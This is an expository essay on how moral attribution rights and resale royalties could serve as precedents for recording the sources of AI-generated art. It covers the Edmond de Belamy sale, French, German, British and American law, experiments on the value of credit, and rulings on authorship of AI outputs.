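# Attribution rights and resale royalties as precedents for recording the sources of AI-generated art

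## The two rights, and what a record of sources would contain

The right of attribution entitles an author to be named as the creator of a work. The resale right, in French the *droit de suite*, entitles a visual artist and the artist's heirs to a percentage of the price when an original work is resold through the art trade. Both rights can apply after the artist no longer owns the work. Image generators, which are AI systems trained on large numbers of existing pictures, have revived interest in both. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed that developers record and disclose whose work a generator draws on, so that the people behind the existing pictures can get credit or money. The two older rights are the obvious precedents to examine for such a record.

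### The Belamy portrait

On 25 October 2018 Christie's in New York sold a portrait on canvas, 70 centimetres square, of a stout man with blurred features, wearing a dark coat and white collar. Obvious, a Paris collective of three friends named Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier, made it with a generative adversarial network (GAN). The computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced this type of image generator in 2014, and the collective named the sitter Edmond de Belamy after Goodfellow ("bel ami" is French for "good friend"). Christie's had estimated $7,000 to $10,000. The winning bid was $350,000, and the buyer's premium raised the price to $432,500, according to Artnet News' *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations*.

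The portrait *Edmond de Belamy* was the only lot in its Christie's sale with no artist listed. Obvious had inked the formula behind a GAN's training where a painter would sign. Christie's called Obvious the "publisher" in the lot entry, *Edmond de Belamy, from La Famille de Belamy*. It also wrote in an essay on the sale, *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence*, that the portrait "is not the product of a human mind".

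This was wrong, and people in the field had already pointed it out. Jason Bailey, who writes the art and technology blog Artnome, had published artist and programmer Robbie Barrat's list of what people do to make a GAN picture: they choose the data, design the network, train it and select from the results. Caselles-Dupré conceded to Bailey, in *The AI Art at Christie’s Is Not What You Think* (2018), that the group's early slogan that creativity isn't only for humans had been "a big mistake".

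Barrat had a more direct interest. He had put online his code for generating paintings with a GAN, some trained networks, and a scraper, a script that downloads paintings in bulk from the website WikiArt. Obvious used the scraper, but it is less clear how much else the group used. Caselles-Dupré told Bailey (2018), in *The Truth Behind Christie’s $432K AI Art Sale*, that they needed Barrat's code mostly for gathering images, and had trained their own network with a public implementation by Soumith Chintala. But he also said, as quoted in Hyperallergic's *Christie's Sells "AI-Generated" Art for $432,500 As Controversy Swirls*, that if one looked only at the code, not much of it had changed.

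The artist Tom White ran Barrat's network and got pictures that look almost exactly like Edmond. This suggests that Obvious used Barrat's network, but two networks of the same design, trained on the same paintings, would probably give similar pictures, and Obvious produced a video of its own training run. Nobody outside the group had a record that could settle whether it had used Barrat's network.

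It is also unclear what Barrat had permitted. In April 2018 he told Obvious that he was happy for them to use the code and that they owed him no credit. He later said that he withdrew this when he learned they were selling the pictures and not running an open-source project. Christie's responded that Obvious had credited Barrat in a blog post, at a panel and in the lot's cataloguing. On a copy of his project page, Barrat asks users to credit him and not to sell the outputs of his trained networks, but this wording may date from after the sale. He told Bailey that he did not much mind the missing credit, but did mind that weak work had taken attention from better artists.

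*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) sets out the candidates for credit and payment. Obvious selected, printed and marketed the image. Goodfellow invented the GAN; Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Chintala developed the variant that Obvious used; Barrat adapted it to paintings. The painters of the portraits are also candidates. Neither Barrat nor the researchers received any of the money. Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with neural networks, told Bailey that Barrat had done two thirds of the work. He called Goodfellow's invention a production tool, like Photoshop, that deserved a polite mention but no artistic credit, and he assigned no share to the painters.

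Most people seem to rank the claims in a similar way. Epstein and colleagues gave participants a short account of an AI artwork and asked them to divide responsibility, and about $400,000 in prize money or fines, among four roles: the artist who trained the algorithm, the curator who chose the picture and brought it to auction, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the "crowd" whose work supplied the training data. Participants gave the artist the most and the crowd the least. When the researchers described the AI as an agent instead of a tool, participants gave the artist less and the technologist more, but the crowd's share of the money did not change significantly. The way Christie's talked about the portrait could therefore have harmed whoever counted as its artist. The ranking is weaker evidence of what each role is owed, because it measures participants' intuitions.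 They might also have given more to a named, living illustrator than to an anonymous crowd.

By 2025 living artists were making that claim for themselves. When Christie's held a sale devoted to AI art that year, thousands of people signed a letter asking the auction house to cancel it. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the letter alleged many of the 34 works came from commercial models that could have been trained on unlicensed, copyrighted art. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a Christie's spokesperson replied that the artists had trained on their own material. The 2018 argument over Edmond had been about a programmer, and nobody complained on behalf of the painters whose work it drew on, most of whom were long dead.

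Another portrait in the Belamy series reached the resale market in 2019, when its first owner offered it at Sotheby's. The entry for the portrait, *La Baronne de Belamy*, is headed with the name Obvious. The trade had settled on whom to call the artist within a year, though nothing about how the pictures were made had changed. The choice affects payment as well as credit, because the named artist collects the royalty wherever a resale right applies.

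### Moral rights, economic rights and style

Copyright systems divide an author's rights into economic rights and moral rights. Economic rights let authors authorise uses of a work. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists reproduction, performance, recording, broadcasting, translation and adaptation among these uses. Authors can sell or license their economic rights, and usually do. Moral rights are personal to the author, and the most widely recognised are the right to claim authorship and the right to oppose changes that would harm the author's reputation. *Understanding Copyright and Related Rights*, a WIPO booklet, explains that a publisher can make copies with the author's permission, but only the author can exercise a moral right. A painter who has sold the copyright in a picture can no longer license posters of it, but in many countries can still require them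 to carry the painter's name.

Of Barrat's two requests, "credit me" is the kind that moral rights serve, and "don't sell the outputs" is economic.

The resale right fits neither family neatly. It concerns money, but it is only a remuneration right, which entitles the artist to be paid for a resale but not to forbid it. The resale also involves no copying, because the same canvas passes to a new owner.

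Copyright also protects only expression, meaning the particular form an author gives a work, and not ideas. In *Why Is AI Art Copyright So Complicated?* (Bailey, 2019), Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, explained this using GANbreeder, a website where users combined pictures to make new ones. Someone who thinks of combining a dog, mountains and a shell may be able to protect the exact image, but cannot stop others from making a similar one.

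Copyright does not protect style, an artist's manner of working. Christie's remarked that Edmond looked "unnervingly" like the work of the painter Glenn Brown, who reworks old masters, but that resemblance would give Brown no copyright claim. He would need to find a recognisable part of one of his own canvases in the picture, or show that someone had copied his paintings to train the network. Many source artists (the people whose works were in a model's training data) could make the second kind of claim even though they could never win on the output alone, but they would need to know what the training data contained.

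### What happens to the pictures in training

The formula on the canvas is a fair summary of how the training works:

`min_G max_D  E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]`

G and D are neural networks, the generator and the discriminator. The symbol x stands for a real portrait and z for a list of random numbers, 100 of them in Barrat's standard settings. G turns z into a picture, G(z). D takes any picture and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the picture is real. The E's denote averages over the real portraits and over the random lists. Training adjusts D to make the whole expression as large as possible, by giving real portraits high scores and generated ones low scores. It adjusts G to make the expression as small as possible, by generating pictures that D scores as real. The two adjustments alternate many thousands of times. In the ideal end state, D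 cannot distinguish real portraits from generated ones, so it returns one half for every picture and the expression equals 2 log ½, or about −1.39.

Real portraits appear only in the first term, which does not include the generator, G. The generator never receives a portrait as input. Its internal settings, or parameters, change only in response to scores from a discriminator that has received portraits. The 15,000 paintings therefore affect G only through a long series of tiny corrections, mixed together across all its parameters.

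Making a picture is then a separate and much shorter operation. In Barrat's instructions, the training command has to point to a folder of images, while the generating command needs only the saved generator file. The program turns fresh random numbers into a picture. Obvious could have deleted every portrait after training and still have printed Edmond. The program doesn't look anything up when it makes a picture, so there are no lookups to log.

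Most newer generators are diffusion models, which work differently but also make pictures without consulting any existing image, unless the user supplies one as a reference. Training adds random noise to captioned images and adjusts a network to predict that noise. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text.

Some generated images do have a recognisable source. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (Ghosh and Fossas, 2022) describes generators that reproduce training images unmodified and others that imitate an artist's logo. Edmond is more typical, in that thousands of paintings contributed to it and none is visible.

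### Three kinds of lineage record

A lineage record is any record of the works, people and tools from which an AI output derives. People who call for one often mean quite different documents.

The simplest record is an origin label, which marks content as made by AI. Edmond had one from the start, since its signature and its catalogue description ("generative Adversarial Network print") both identified it as AI-made. The label named no painter or programmer. If anything, it helped to hide them by encouraging the story that a machine had worked alone.

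In a training-data disclosure, the developer states which works or sources were used in training. A short disclosure for the Belamy series would describe the training set as about 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century, downloaded from WikiArt. A full one would list every painting and painter. The painters' names were available on WikiArt, which *Understanding and Creating Art with AI* (Cetinic and She, 2021) describes as a collection of some 85,000 images labelled by artist, style and genre. But Barrat's scraper sorted its downloads by genre, and training a GAN does not require artists' names.

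Developers have left out creators' names on a far larger scale. Ghosh and Fossas cite an analysis of COCO's 2017 set of unlabelled images, part of a widely used research collection. Of the 123,403 images with licence information, 6,614 were free of conditions and the rest required attribution. The database linked to each image file but did not identify its author. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, conclude that there is no complete system for recording the origins of training data. They find that the loss of this information is worst where developers merge hundreds of smaller collections into one.

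Even a perfect disclosure would describe only the model, not the individual picture. The same list of 15,000 portraits would apply to Edmond, the Baronne and every image that Obvious rejected.

Output attribution, the more ambitious idea, would name or weight the training works that influenced a particular output. For Edmond, it might give a handful of portraits of churchmen a few per cent each and most of the others close to zero. No one has published such a list, and whether the available methods could produce a trustworthy one is a hard technical question. Without weights, the money could only be divided equally, and the full $432,500 sale price split over 15,000 portraits comes to less than $29 each.

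Barrat would appear in none of these three documents. His claim rested on code, so only a record that covered tools and their makers would have included him. The GANbreeder site had a similar gap. The artist Alexander Reben took images from it, believing that the software had generated them at random, and had them painted on canvas. Other users then recognised what they considered their own work. Reben told Bailey that he could not check because "there are no records of who made what".

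### What the rights do

The right of attribution, the resale right and the rules around them are easier to understand if we separate the things they do for the holder.

1. Naming. The holder can require that the work carry the holder's name. Barrat wanted this at one point and waived it at another.
2. Refusing a false credit. A person can object to being presented as the author of something that person did not make. A Reuters headline announced a "robot-made Rembrandt for sale", and Caselles-Dupré protested to Bailey (2018), in *Collective Behind Christie’s AI Art Tells All*, that the project had nothing to do with Rembrandt. Rembrandt was in no position to protest. Living artists whose manner people imitate with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, are.
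3. Obtaining information. A claim is worth little to someone who does not know that there is anything to claim. Barrat knew that Obvious was using his code because the group wrote to him about it, but a painter whose canvas was one of 15,000 could hardly expect such a message.
4. Being paid, which requires a sum to take a share of, someone who owes it and a rule for dividing it.
5. Binding all of these to a person, who can assert them, waive them or, in many countries, leave them to heirs.

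The last item is the hardest to apply to the Belamy portrait. Obvious put an equation where the law expects an author, but an equation cannot hold a right to credit or payment. The people who contributed to the portrait were the three who chose it, a programmer who wrote some of the code, and painters from several centuries. Whether any of them could hold one of these rights in the picture, or only in the works that went into it, depends on what each right requires of its holder.

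## The right to be named as author: where it came from and what it requires

When French judges first enforced an author's right to be named, no statute granted it. The decree of 1793, France's first copyright law, gave authors only financial rights, namely the exclusive right to sell and distribute their works and to assign that right to others. Judges could interpret the decree but had no authority to add to it. But authors kept bringing them complaints that it did not cover, often about works they had already sold.

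### The early cases

In *From the Providence of Kings to Copyrighted Things (and French Moral Rights)*, Peeler traced the oldest of these cases through the French law reports. *Masson de Puitneuf v. Musard*, in the reports for 1836, concerned a concert director who had bought the right to use a composer's music and then billed it under a made-up name. The court held that the composer could insist on his real name, because leaving it out might damage his reputation. In *Vergniaud v. Roret* (1848), the Paris court of appeal ruled that nobody could add to or replace the names of a work's authors.

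At the same time, buyers were learning that owning a copyright did not let them change a work however they liked. In 1845 a bookseller named Lehuby had bought all the rights in some children's books by Marquam, an English Protestant. To sell them to Catholic schools, he cut forty to fifty of about 400 pages, particularly passages on religion. A Paris court made him restore the text.

Writers could still easily lose the right to be named. Auguste Maquet, a history teacher, wrote *The Three Musketeers* and many other novels with Alexandre Dumas, but only Dumas signed them. Mombert (2022), in *Dans les archives d’un atelier littéraire*, compared the 101 surviving sheets of Maquet's draft of *The Three Musketeers* with the printed text. Maquet supplied a plot outline, sketches of the dialogue, and historical passages that Dumas kept almost word for word. Dumas rewrote the rest, invented some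 of the most memorable scenes and turned about a hundred small pages into two hundred printed ones.

Maquet sued for recognition as co-author and lost in February 1858. He had accepted payment under agreements with Dumas, and the court treated Dumas as the sole owner of the novels. Most of the evidence of who wrote what is gone, because Dumas usually destroyed Maquet's drafts after rewriting them.

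### The work as part of its author

Reputation is a narrow basis for the right, because authors with no reputation, or a very secure one, lose little when their name is left off a work. German philosophers offered a broader basis, the bond between authors and their work.

Immanuel Kant argued in a 1785 essay that a book is a speech the author makes to the public through the publisher, so a pirate printer makes the author speak without consent. He did not extend the argument to pictures, because he thought a work of art was a thing and not a speech, and that its lawful owner could copy it and sell the copies. Georg Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821) was more useful to artists. Hegel held that people can put their abilities into an external object and sell it, but cannot sell the whole of their abilities, because that would be selling their personality.

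Jurists built competing theories from this material. Otto von Gierke classed the author's entire right as a right of personality. Josef Kohler split it into a property right in the work, which an author can sell, and a separate personal right, which the author keeps. French law followed the two-part model. The jurist André Morillot named the personal part *droit moral* in 1872. German law settled on a single right with inseparable personal and economic sides. This disagreement explains why the right to be named lasts forever in France but expires in Germany.

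The personality theory had reached the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, by 1902. The court ruled that an author's copyright formed part of the property to be divided between a married couple, but added that no transfer could take away the author's control over the integrity of the work. The online archive Primary Sources on Copyright quotes the judges as calling this right "inherent in his very personality".

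### Article 6bis and the French code

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, dates from 1886 and at first had no provision on moral rights. An Italian delegation urged member countries to recognise them at the 1928 Rome conference, according to *Wrongful Convictions*, an essay on authors' rights in the nineteenth century. This led to Article 6bis, which lets an author claim authorship of a work and object to changes that would harm the author's honour or reputation, even after transferring the copyright.

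The Rome text left the conditions for exercising these rights to each country. Later revisions required the moral rights to last at least as long as the economic rights, although a country whose law ended some of these moral rights at the author's death when it joined could keep that rule. Article 6bis also leaves remedies to national law, which is a large concession because a country can recognise the right but give authors little recourse against a breach.

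France first wrote the right into legislation in 1957, more than a century after the concert director's case. The rule is now Article L. 121-1 of the 1992 intellectual property code, which gives authors a right to respect for their name, their status as author and their work. The right is perpetual, and authors can neither give it away nor lose it by failing to use it. It passes to their heirs, and an author can also use a will to let someone else exercise it.

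### How a claim works in France

Suppose that a French magazine prints a photograph without the photographer's name.

The right belongs to the person who took the picture, so it is unclear how it applies to a picture that no person took. The 1709 Blog (2016), which covers copyright law, describes a dispute between a studio and Pierre L. over the studio's photographs. The Court of Cassation held that the studio had no moral rights to enforce. A company cannot hold them even if it commissioned the work, employed the photographer and owns all the economic rights. The photographer could have sued over a missing credit, but she was not a party to the case.

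The magazine owes the photographer credit because it made the picture public, even if the two never dealt with each other. A collector who hangs a print at home without a label owes nothing, because that use isn't public. The photographer does not have to register the picture or announce the claim in advance.

The form of the credit varies by trade. A book publisher must put the author's name, pseudonym or mark on every copy unless the contract provides otherwise, and in other trades custom largely decides where the name goes and how big it is. Authors choose the name they are credited under and can also stay anonymous.

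The right to be named as author never expires. The 1709 Blog's *Auguste’s Rodin’s works are now in the public domain* (2017) reports on a man who reproduced Rodin's sculptures after the copyright had run out. He accepted that an author's moral rights are perpetual but argued that his copies were good enough to respect them.

Photographers cannot permanently give up the right to be named. They can agree to let a picture appear without a credit, as ghostwriters often do with their writing, but they can later change their minds. A modern Maquet could sell all the income from the novels and still ask to be named on the cover if he could prove his share of the writing.

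### Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States

The magazine's photographer would have much the same claim in Germany, under the copyright act of 1965. In the United Kingdom, the claim would probably fail under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. In the United States, the photographer would have no claim under the federal naming right, which is set out in the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 (VARA).

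| | France | Germany | United Kingdom | United States (VARA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works covered | Works of authorship generally | Works of authorship generally | Most works, with exceptions for employees and the press | Single or limited-edition paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and exhibition photographs |
| Step needed first | None | None | Assertion by the author | None |
| Waiver | Never final | Limited; the core of the right stays with the author | Signed document, which can cover future works | Signed document naming the work and the uses |
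| Duration | Perpetual | 70 years after death | 70 years after death | The author's life, for works made since June 1991 |

The German term follows from the single-right theory. If the personal and economic sides are one right, they have to end together.

British law is unusual in that authors have a right to a clear and reasonably prominent credit, but nobody infringes it until the author has asserted it. This is why British books carry the familiar line at the front declaring that the author asserts the moral right to be identified. An assertion in the contract that sells the copyright binds the buyer and everyone who gets rights through the buyer, while one in any other signed document binds only people who have had notice of it. Authors who wait too long to assert the right can expect a court to take the delay into account when it decides on a remedy.

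Artists can also assert the right for public exhibitions by putting their name on the canvas, frame or mount before parting with a picture. This binds every later owner, even if the label has since fallen off. But Parliament exempted pictures that authors make or supply for newspapers and magazines, so an uncredited photograph in the press is usually lawful.

Critics have called the assertion rule a formality that is hard to reconcile with the Berne Convention, which bars countries from making authors' rights depend on formalities. Defenders reply that Article 6bis grants a right "to claim" authorship, and an author has to make a claim. Whether or not the rule complies with the Convention, it addresses a practical problem that a record of sources would also face, which is that people who owe a credit need some way to find out that they owe it.

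The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989, on the view that American law already met Article 6bis. Congress passed VARA in 1990 and deliberately kept it narrow. As Peeler explains, a painting, drawing, print or sculpture qualifies only if it exists in a single copy or in an edition of no more than 200 that the artist has signed and numbered. Photographs qualify only if the photographer made them for exhibition and signed them. Congress left out posters, books, magazines, films, applied art, electronic publications and anything made for hire.

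Under VARA, the right to be named applies only to the original work, so a magazine that reproduces a qualifying painting does not have to name the painter. *Edmond de Belamy*, a single print on canvas, has the required physical form, though whether it has an author in the legal sense is a separate question. A picture that exists only as a file on a website does not have the required form.

Most American creators therefore get credit by bargaining for it or through the customs of their trade. Film studios and guilds negotiate the order and size of names on the screen. Creative Commons, which publishes free standard licences, found that about 98 per cent of its users chose to require credit, and in 2004 it stopped offering licences without that condition. Trademark law might have protected some of the remaining creators, but the Supreme Court's 2003 *Dastar* decision ruled out most such claims.

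### How far back the duty reaches

Under existing law, whether the author of a new work must name the author of an old one depends on whether protected expression from the old work survives in the new one. A translator chooses every word, but the story and its order remain the novelist's, so both names belong on the book. The Berne Convention protects translations and adaptations as works in their own right, without reducing the rights in the original. If a playwright then adapts the translation for the stage, the credits can include the novelist, the translator and the playwright, as long as something recognisable from each remains.

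People once disagreed about whether a translation needed the original author's consent. Kant thought that a translation was not piracy, because it was no longer the same speech by the same author. English lawyers were arguing about translations from the 1720s. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, it was still uncertain in nineteenth-century France whether an unauthorised translation infringed the original author's right, and commentators contradicted themselves until a court of appeal took up the question in 1845. French law now requires the author's consent for both translations and adaptations.

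Influence creates no duty to name the earlier artist. A painter who learned from Picasso how to break up a guitar into planes does not have to credit him, because a way of painting guitars is a style. A painter who copies a particular Picasso guitar may have to. The tests for separating these cases vary by country. British courts ask whether the new work takes a substantial part of the old one, and the right to be named applies to a substantial part as well as to the whole. German judges used to ask whether the borrowed features had faded behind the individuality of the new work. Since 2021, the test in the German statute has been whether the new work keeps a sufficient distance from the old. None of these tests is precise, and reasonable judges can disagree about a collage or a painting based on a photograph.

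In France, an author's moral right never expires, and a dispute over two sequels to *Les Misérables* tested its limits. Victor Hugo's great-great-grandson asked for €675,000 and a ban on the novels, which were published in 2001. The case concerned respect for the work rather than attribution, since nobody had hidden Hugo's name. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court of appeal upheld the claim in 2004 but awarded only symbolic damages. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 2007, holding that the freedom to create allows others to write sequels once the copyright has expired. The observatory adds that very few heirs enforce an ancestor's moral right more than a century later, so the perpetual right matters less in practice than in law.

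Under the Berne Convention's quotation exception, anyone who quotes a work must mention the source, and must name the author if the name appears on the work. If an earlier user has removed the name from a picture, the next user may have no name to pass on.

Two features of the lineage rule matter for any wider record of sources. A novelist gets a credit if the plot survives in the film but not for merely inspiring the director, and there is no smaller credit in between. The rule also depends on what is in the new work, so a perfect account of everything the director read before filming would not change who is credited. If thousands of paintings each contributed a little to a generated picture and none is recognisable in it, they count only as influences, however well someone has documented the training.

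### What creators give up for credit

Some of the case for naming rests on how much creators care about it. Sprigman, Buccafusco and Burns (2013), in *What’s a Name Worth?*, tried to measure this in money. They asked people to enter a photograph in a contest, telling them that it would compete with 99 others for a $1,000 prize. Each participant then named the lowest price at which they would sell their chance of the prize to a buyer. (The buyer did not exist, as the researchers explained afterwards.)

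The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups. Sellers in the first group received only cash. In the second, a seller whose photograph won would also have it published on a major website without their name. In the third, the website would name the photographer. Sellers who value credit should ask for less cash in the third group, since they also receive credit.

The researchers ran this on 180 casual photographers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and on 77 professionals and serious amateurs. These were the average asking prices:

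| What a seller could get | Casual photographers | Professionals and serious amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $177 | $440 |
| Cash, and publication without credit if the photograph won | $227 | $339 |
| Cash, and publication with credit if the photograph won | $132 | $235 |

Credit lowered the price in both samples, but the evidence is only moderately strong. Among the casual photographers, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the credited group and the other two combined about one time in twenty. Among the serious photographers, the evidence for a gap between the credited and cash-only groups is slightly stronger. All the prices were also far above $10, which is what a one-in-a-hundred chance of $1,000 is worth. The serious photographers put their chance of winning at about 50 per cent.

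Sprigman and colleagues estimate from this that the serious photographers valued attribution at $415. They divided the $205 gap between the cash-only and credited groups by the participants' own estimate of their chance of winning. The $415 figure deserves little weight because the participants were far too optimistic about their chances and because it includes the value of publication itself. The gap between publication with and without credit, which isolates the value of being named, was $104, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

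The third experiment is the most relevant to lawmakers because it tested what happens when creators start out with a right to credit. Participants, again from Mechanical Turk, uploaded a photograph that a designer might use in an entry for a $200 design contest. Half set a price after learning that the designer would credit them. They then learned that some designers did not want to share credit, and set a price for uncredited use. The other half started without credit and then set a price for credited use.

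Participants who began with credit asked for an average of $40.17 if they kept it and $54.94 if they gave it up. Those who began without credit asked for an average of $42.36, or $38.75 if they received it. Credit was thus worth about four times as much to people who already had it ($14.77) as to people who had to buy it ($3.61). In another version, the researchers told participants that the starting rule came from US copyright law, but this did not change how much they valued credit.

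Sprigman and colleagues attribute the ratio to loss aversion, the tendency to ask more to part with something than one would pay to acquire it. They conclude that a waivable right to credit might make licences harder to agree, because a user who wants to leave out the name has to pay the higher price. A right that creators cannot waive, as in France, would rule out that trade. In *What's in a Name?*, the law professor Schultz (2012) reviewed an early version of the study and agreed that it does not support mandatory attribution.

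The conclusion depends on treating the lower figure as the true one. Someone who believes that authors are owed their names could instead see $3.61 as what people offer when they have to pay for something that should already be theirs. The experiment does not show which reading is right. The wording may also have affected the result, since people told that a designer does not want to share credit could raise their price out of annoyance. The researchers stress that they tested only photography, where creators have low expectations of credit, and that painters or writers might value it more.

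All three experiments also asked people about a whole picture of their own, with their name to appear beside it or beside a design based on it. A line in a list of 15,000 source artists is much less credit, so the prices that photographers put on a byline are a poor guide to its value.

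## Which rights need a human author

The composers, novelists and photographers who fought for a credit had all made something themselves, but the computer scientist Stephen Thaler sought credit for a machine. His generative system, the Creativity Machine, produced a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and he asked the US Copyright Office to register it with the machine as its author. The Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

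### Why a synthetic output has nobody to name

The Supreme Court's refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not endorse it. *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the justices could still take up the question in another case. The appeals court held that a human being must be the author in the first instance, but did not decide how much a person has to contribute when AI is a tool. It also declined to consider Thaler's fallback argument that he was the author, because he had told the Copyright Office that the machine was.

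In a 2020 experiment by Epstein and colleagues, the technologist's share of the credit rose when the researchers called the AI an agent. Thaler was in a similar position, but when he called his own system an author, the courts refused him copyright. The law does not give credit to a machine's builder just because nobody else can claim it.

In July 2026, the legal scholars Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2026) addressed this question in *Rapport de mission relatif au statut des productions de l’intelligence artificielle*, a report to the CSPLA, the council that advises France's culture minister on copyright. They concede that neither the French code nor the Berne Convention defines an author as a human being, but argue that the rules make little sense unless authors are human. Copyright usually runs from the author's death, and a work qualifies only if it is original, meaning that it bears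 the imprint of its author's personality. An American court rejected a copyright claim made on behalf of a monkey that had photographed itself. Giving AI systems legal personality would not make them authors, because companies already have it and French courts do not accept them as authors. Legal personality is the capacity to own property and go to court, whereas originality depends on an individual's own way of seeing things.

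The objection that this only shows whom the drafters had in mind is fair for economic rights, since someone could profit from an exclusive right in a picture that nobody made. It is much weaker against the right of attribution, which exists to protect the bond between a person and a work. Without such a person, there is no bond to protect and nobody to choose the name the work carries.

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier therefore place synthetic outputs, which people generate without significant creative choices, in the public domain from the moment of generation, with no moral rights attached. Rodin's sculptures are also in the public domain, but in France his right to be named as their author continues, whereas a synthetic output never had an author's rights. If a machine made *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* autonomously, as Thaler said, anyone can print it on a poster without naming him or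 the machine.

The two scholars see an advantage in this rule, which gives publishers and producers a reason to keep people involved in making a work if they want an exclusive right to license it or act against copies.

### Economic rights without an author

Since 1988, the United Kingdom has granted copyright in works with no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, the "author" of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The copyright lasts 50 years. When the bill was before Parliament in 1987, Lord Young described it as the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with the advent of artificial intelligence.

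But section 79 of the same Act excludes computer-generated works from the right to be identified as author. Parliament treated the person who made the arrangements as the author so that someone would hold a right they could sell. That person can license the picture and sue people who copy it, but cannot insist on a credit.

It is unclear whether section 9(3) provides even economic rights. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the section covers only original works, and courts now understand originality as the author's own intellectual creation, with a personal touch. A qualifying work would therefore need to show someone's personality yet have no human author. Neubauer, Wynn and Bown (2026), in *AI, Authorship, Copyright, and Human Originality*, read the section as a way around the originality test. The government thinks a court would probably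 give the section some meaning, because Parliament intended it to have an effect, but no case law shows what that meaning would be. Similar provisions in India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore are also largely untested.

In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection and keep ordinary copyright for works that people make with AI's help. In its consultation, 78 per cent of those who answered the relevant questions online opposed keeping the protection. This is weak evidence, because fewer than half of all respondents answered those questions and most came from the creative industries. It is more persuasive that hardly anyone could show that they relied on the provision, and that OpenAI told the government it would be unaffected, since it claims no copyright in its models' outputs. The proposal is not yet law.

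Ukraine also split economic rights from the right to be named in a 2022 law. The law created a separate 25-year right in objects that a computer program generates without a person's direct participation. This right belongs to the program's authors or lawful users and includes no personal rights.

Producers' rights can also exist without a human author. In Britain, a recording of birdsong gets the same protection as a recording of a song, because the aim is to reward the producer's investment. AI-generated music and video could keep this protection even if section 9(3) is repealed. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier acknowledge that the French rules on producers' rights, read literally, might also cover synthetic content. They recommend excluding it because they fear that synthetic tracks would draw on royalty pools that human creators share. This concern assumes that payment can arise without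 an author. Whether it should is a policy choice on which legislators have differed, but none of these schemes gives anyone a right to be named.

### How much a person has to do

Most AI pictures involve somebody's choices. A picture in which those choices are creative and visible is a hybrid work, and its author has the same rights as any other author, including the right of attribution. Deciding which pictures qualify is difficult.

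The EU's Court of Justice set out the current standard for originality on 4 December 2025 in *Mio/Konektra*, a pair of disputes about furniture. A work is original if it reflects its author's personality by expressing free and creative choices. Choices do not count if technical, ergonomic or safety constraints dictate them, or if they merely follow the conventions of the trade. Courts cannot presume that a free choice was creative. The author's intentions matter only so far as they show in the object.

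Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier argue that this standard can be applied to AI pictures without change. They identify the relevant choices using *Painer*, a 2011 case in which the same court considered what a portrait photographer decides before, during and after taking the picture.

| Stage | The photographer's choices | The user directed the image | The user left it to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
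| Before | Setting, pose, lighting | A specific project or instructions whose details appear in the picture | A generic prompt |
| During | Framing, angle, atmosphere | Successive changes that gradually shape the picture | Rerunning general instructions and picking a result |
| After | Development, editing software | Substantial retouching, or use in a larger composition | Using the raw result, or only correcting errors |

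Creative direction at one stage is enough for authorship, provided that it shows in the picture. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier also ask whether the user was interchangeable. If anyone giving similarly generic instructions would have got the same kind of picture, the result bears nobody's personal imprint. They do not ask whether the user could reproduce the picture exactly, because these systems give a different result each time.

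Writing a long prompt is often not enough to give the user copyright in the output. In February 2026 a Munich court considered logos that a user had generated, one of them with a 1,700-character prompt. The court found the prompt's descriptions too general to determine what the logo would look like, and compared them to a written specification for a human developer. The user's hard work and paid subscription made no difference. The American copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg makes a similar point with a line from *The Little Prince*. "Draw me a sheep" is only an idea. A request for a violet-curled, diabolical sheep charging at the prince while his rose looks on with satisfaction might be a literary work, but copyright in those words would not automatically extend to the picture.

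Repeating a prompt does little to make the user an author. The Spanish law professor Cámara Águila gave Google's Gemini the same detailed prompt a few minutes apart, and the four images differed radically in pose, setting, colours and style. She compares this to rolling dice. The Munich court and the Düsseldorf court of appeal both held that picking one result from several is not enough on its own to establish authorship.

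Users have had the most success claiming copyright based on work they did after generating an image. A court in Changshu, China, recognized copyright in an image in 2024 because its maker had used Photoshop to rework the output of the image generator Midjourney. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office agreed to register *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had repeatedly altered parts of a generated image with an AI editing tool. The Office based the registration on the maker's selection and arrangement of the generated material.

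American and European approaches differ in how much of a work they protect when a user qualifies as an author. The US Copyright Office considers how far a person controlled the expression and separates the human parts from the rest. In 2023 it accepted the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but excluded the individual generated images. It also holds that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier argue that under the European approach, a picture that passes the threshold is protected as a whole. An illustrator whose picture passes could therefore require a credit on all of it, including details the system supplied.

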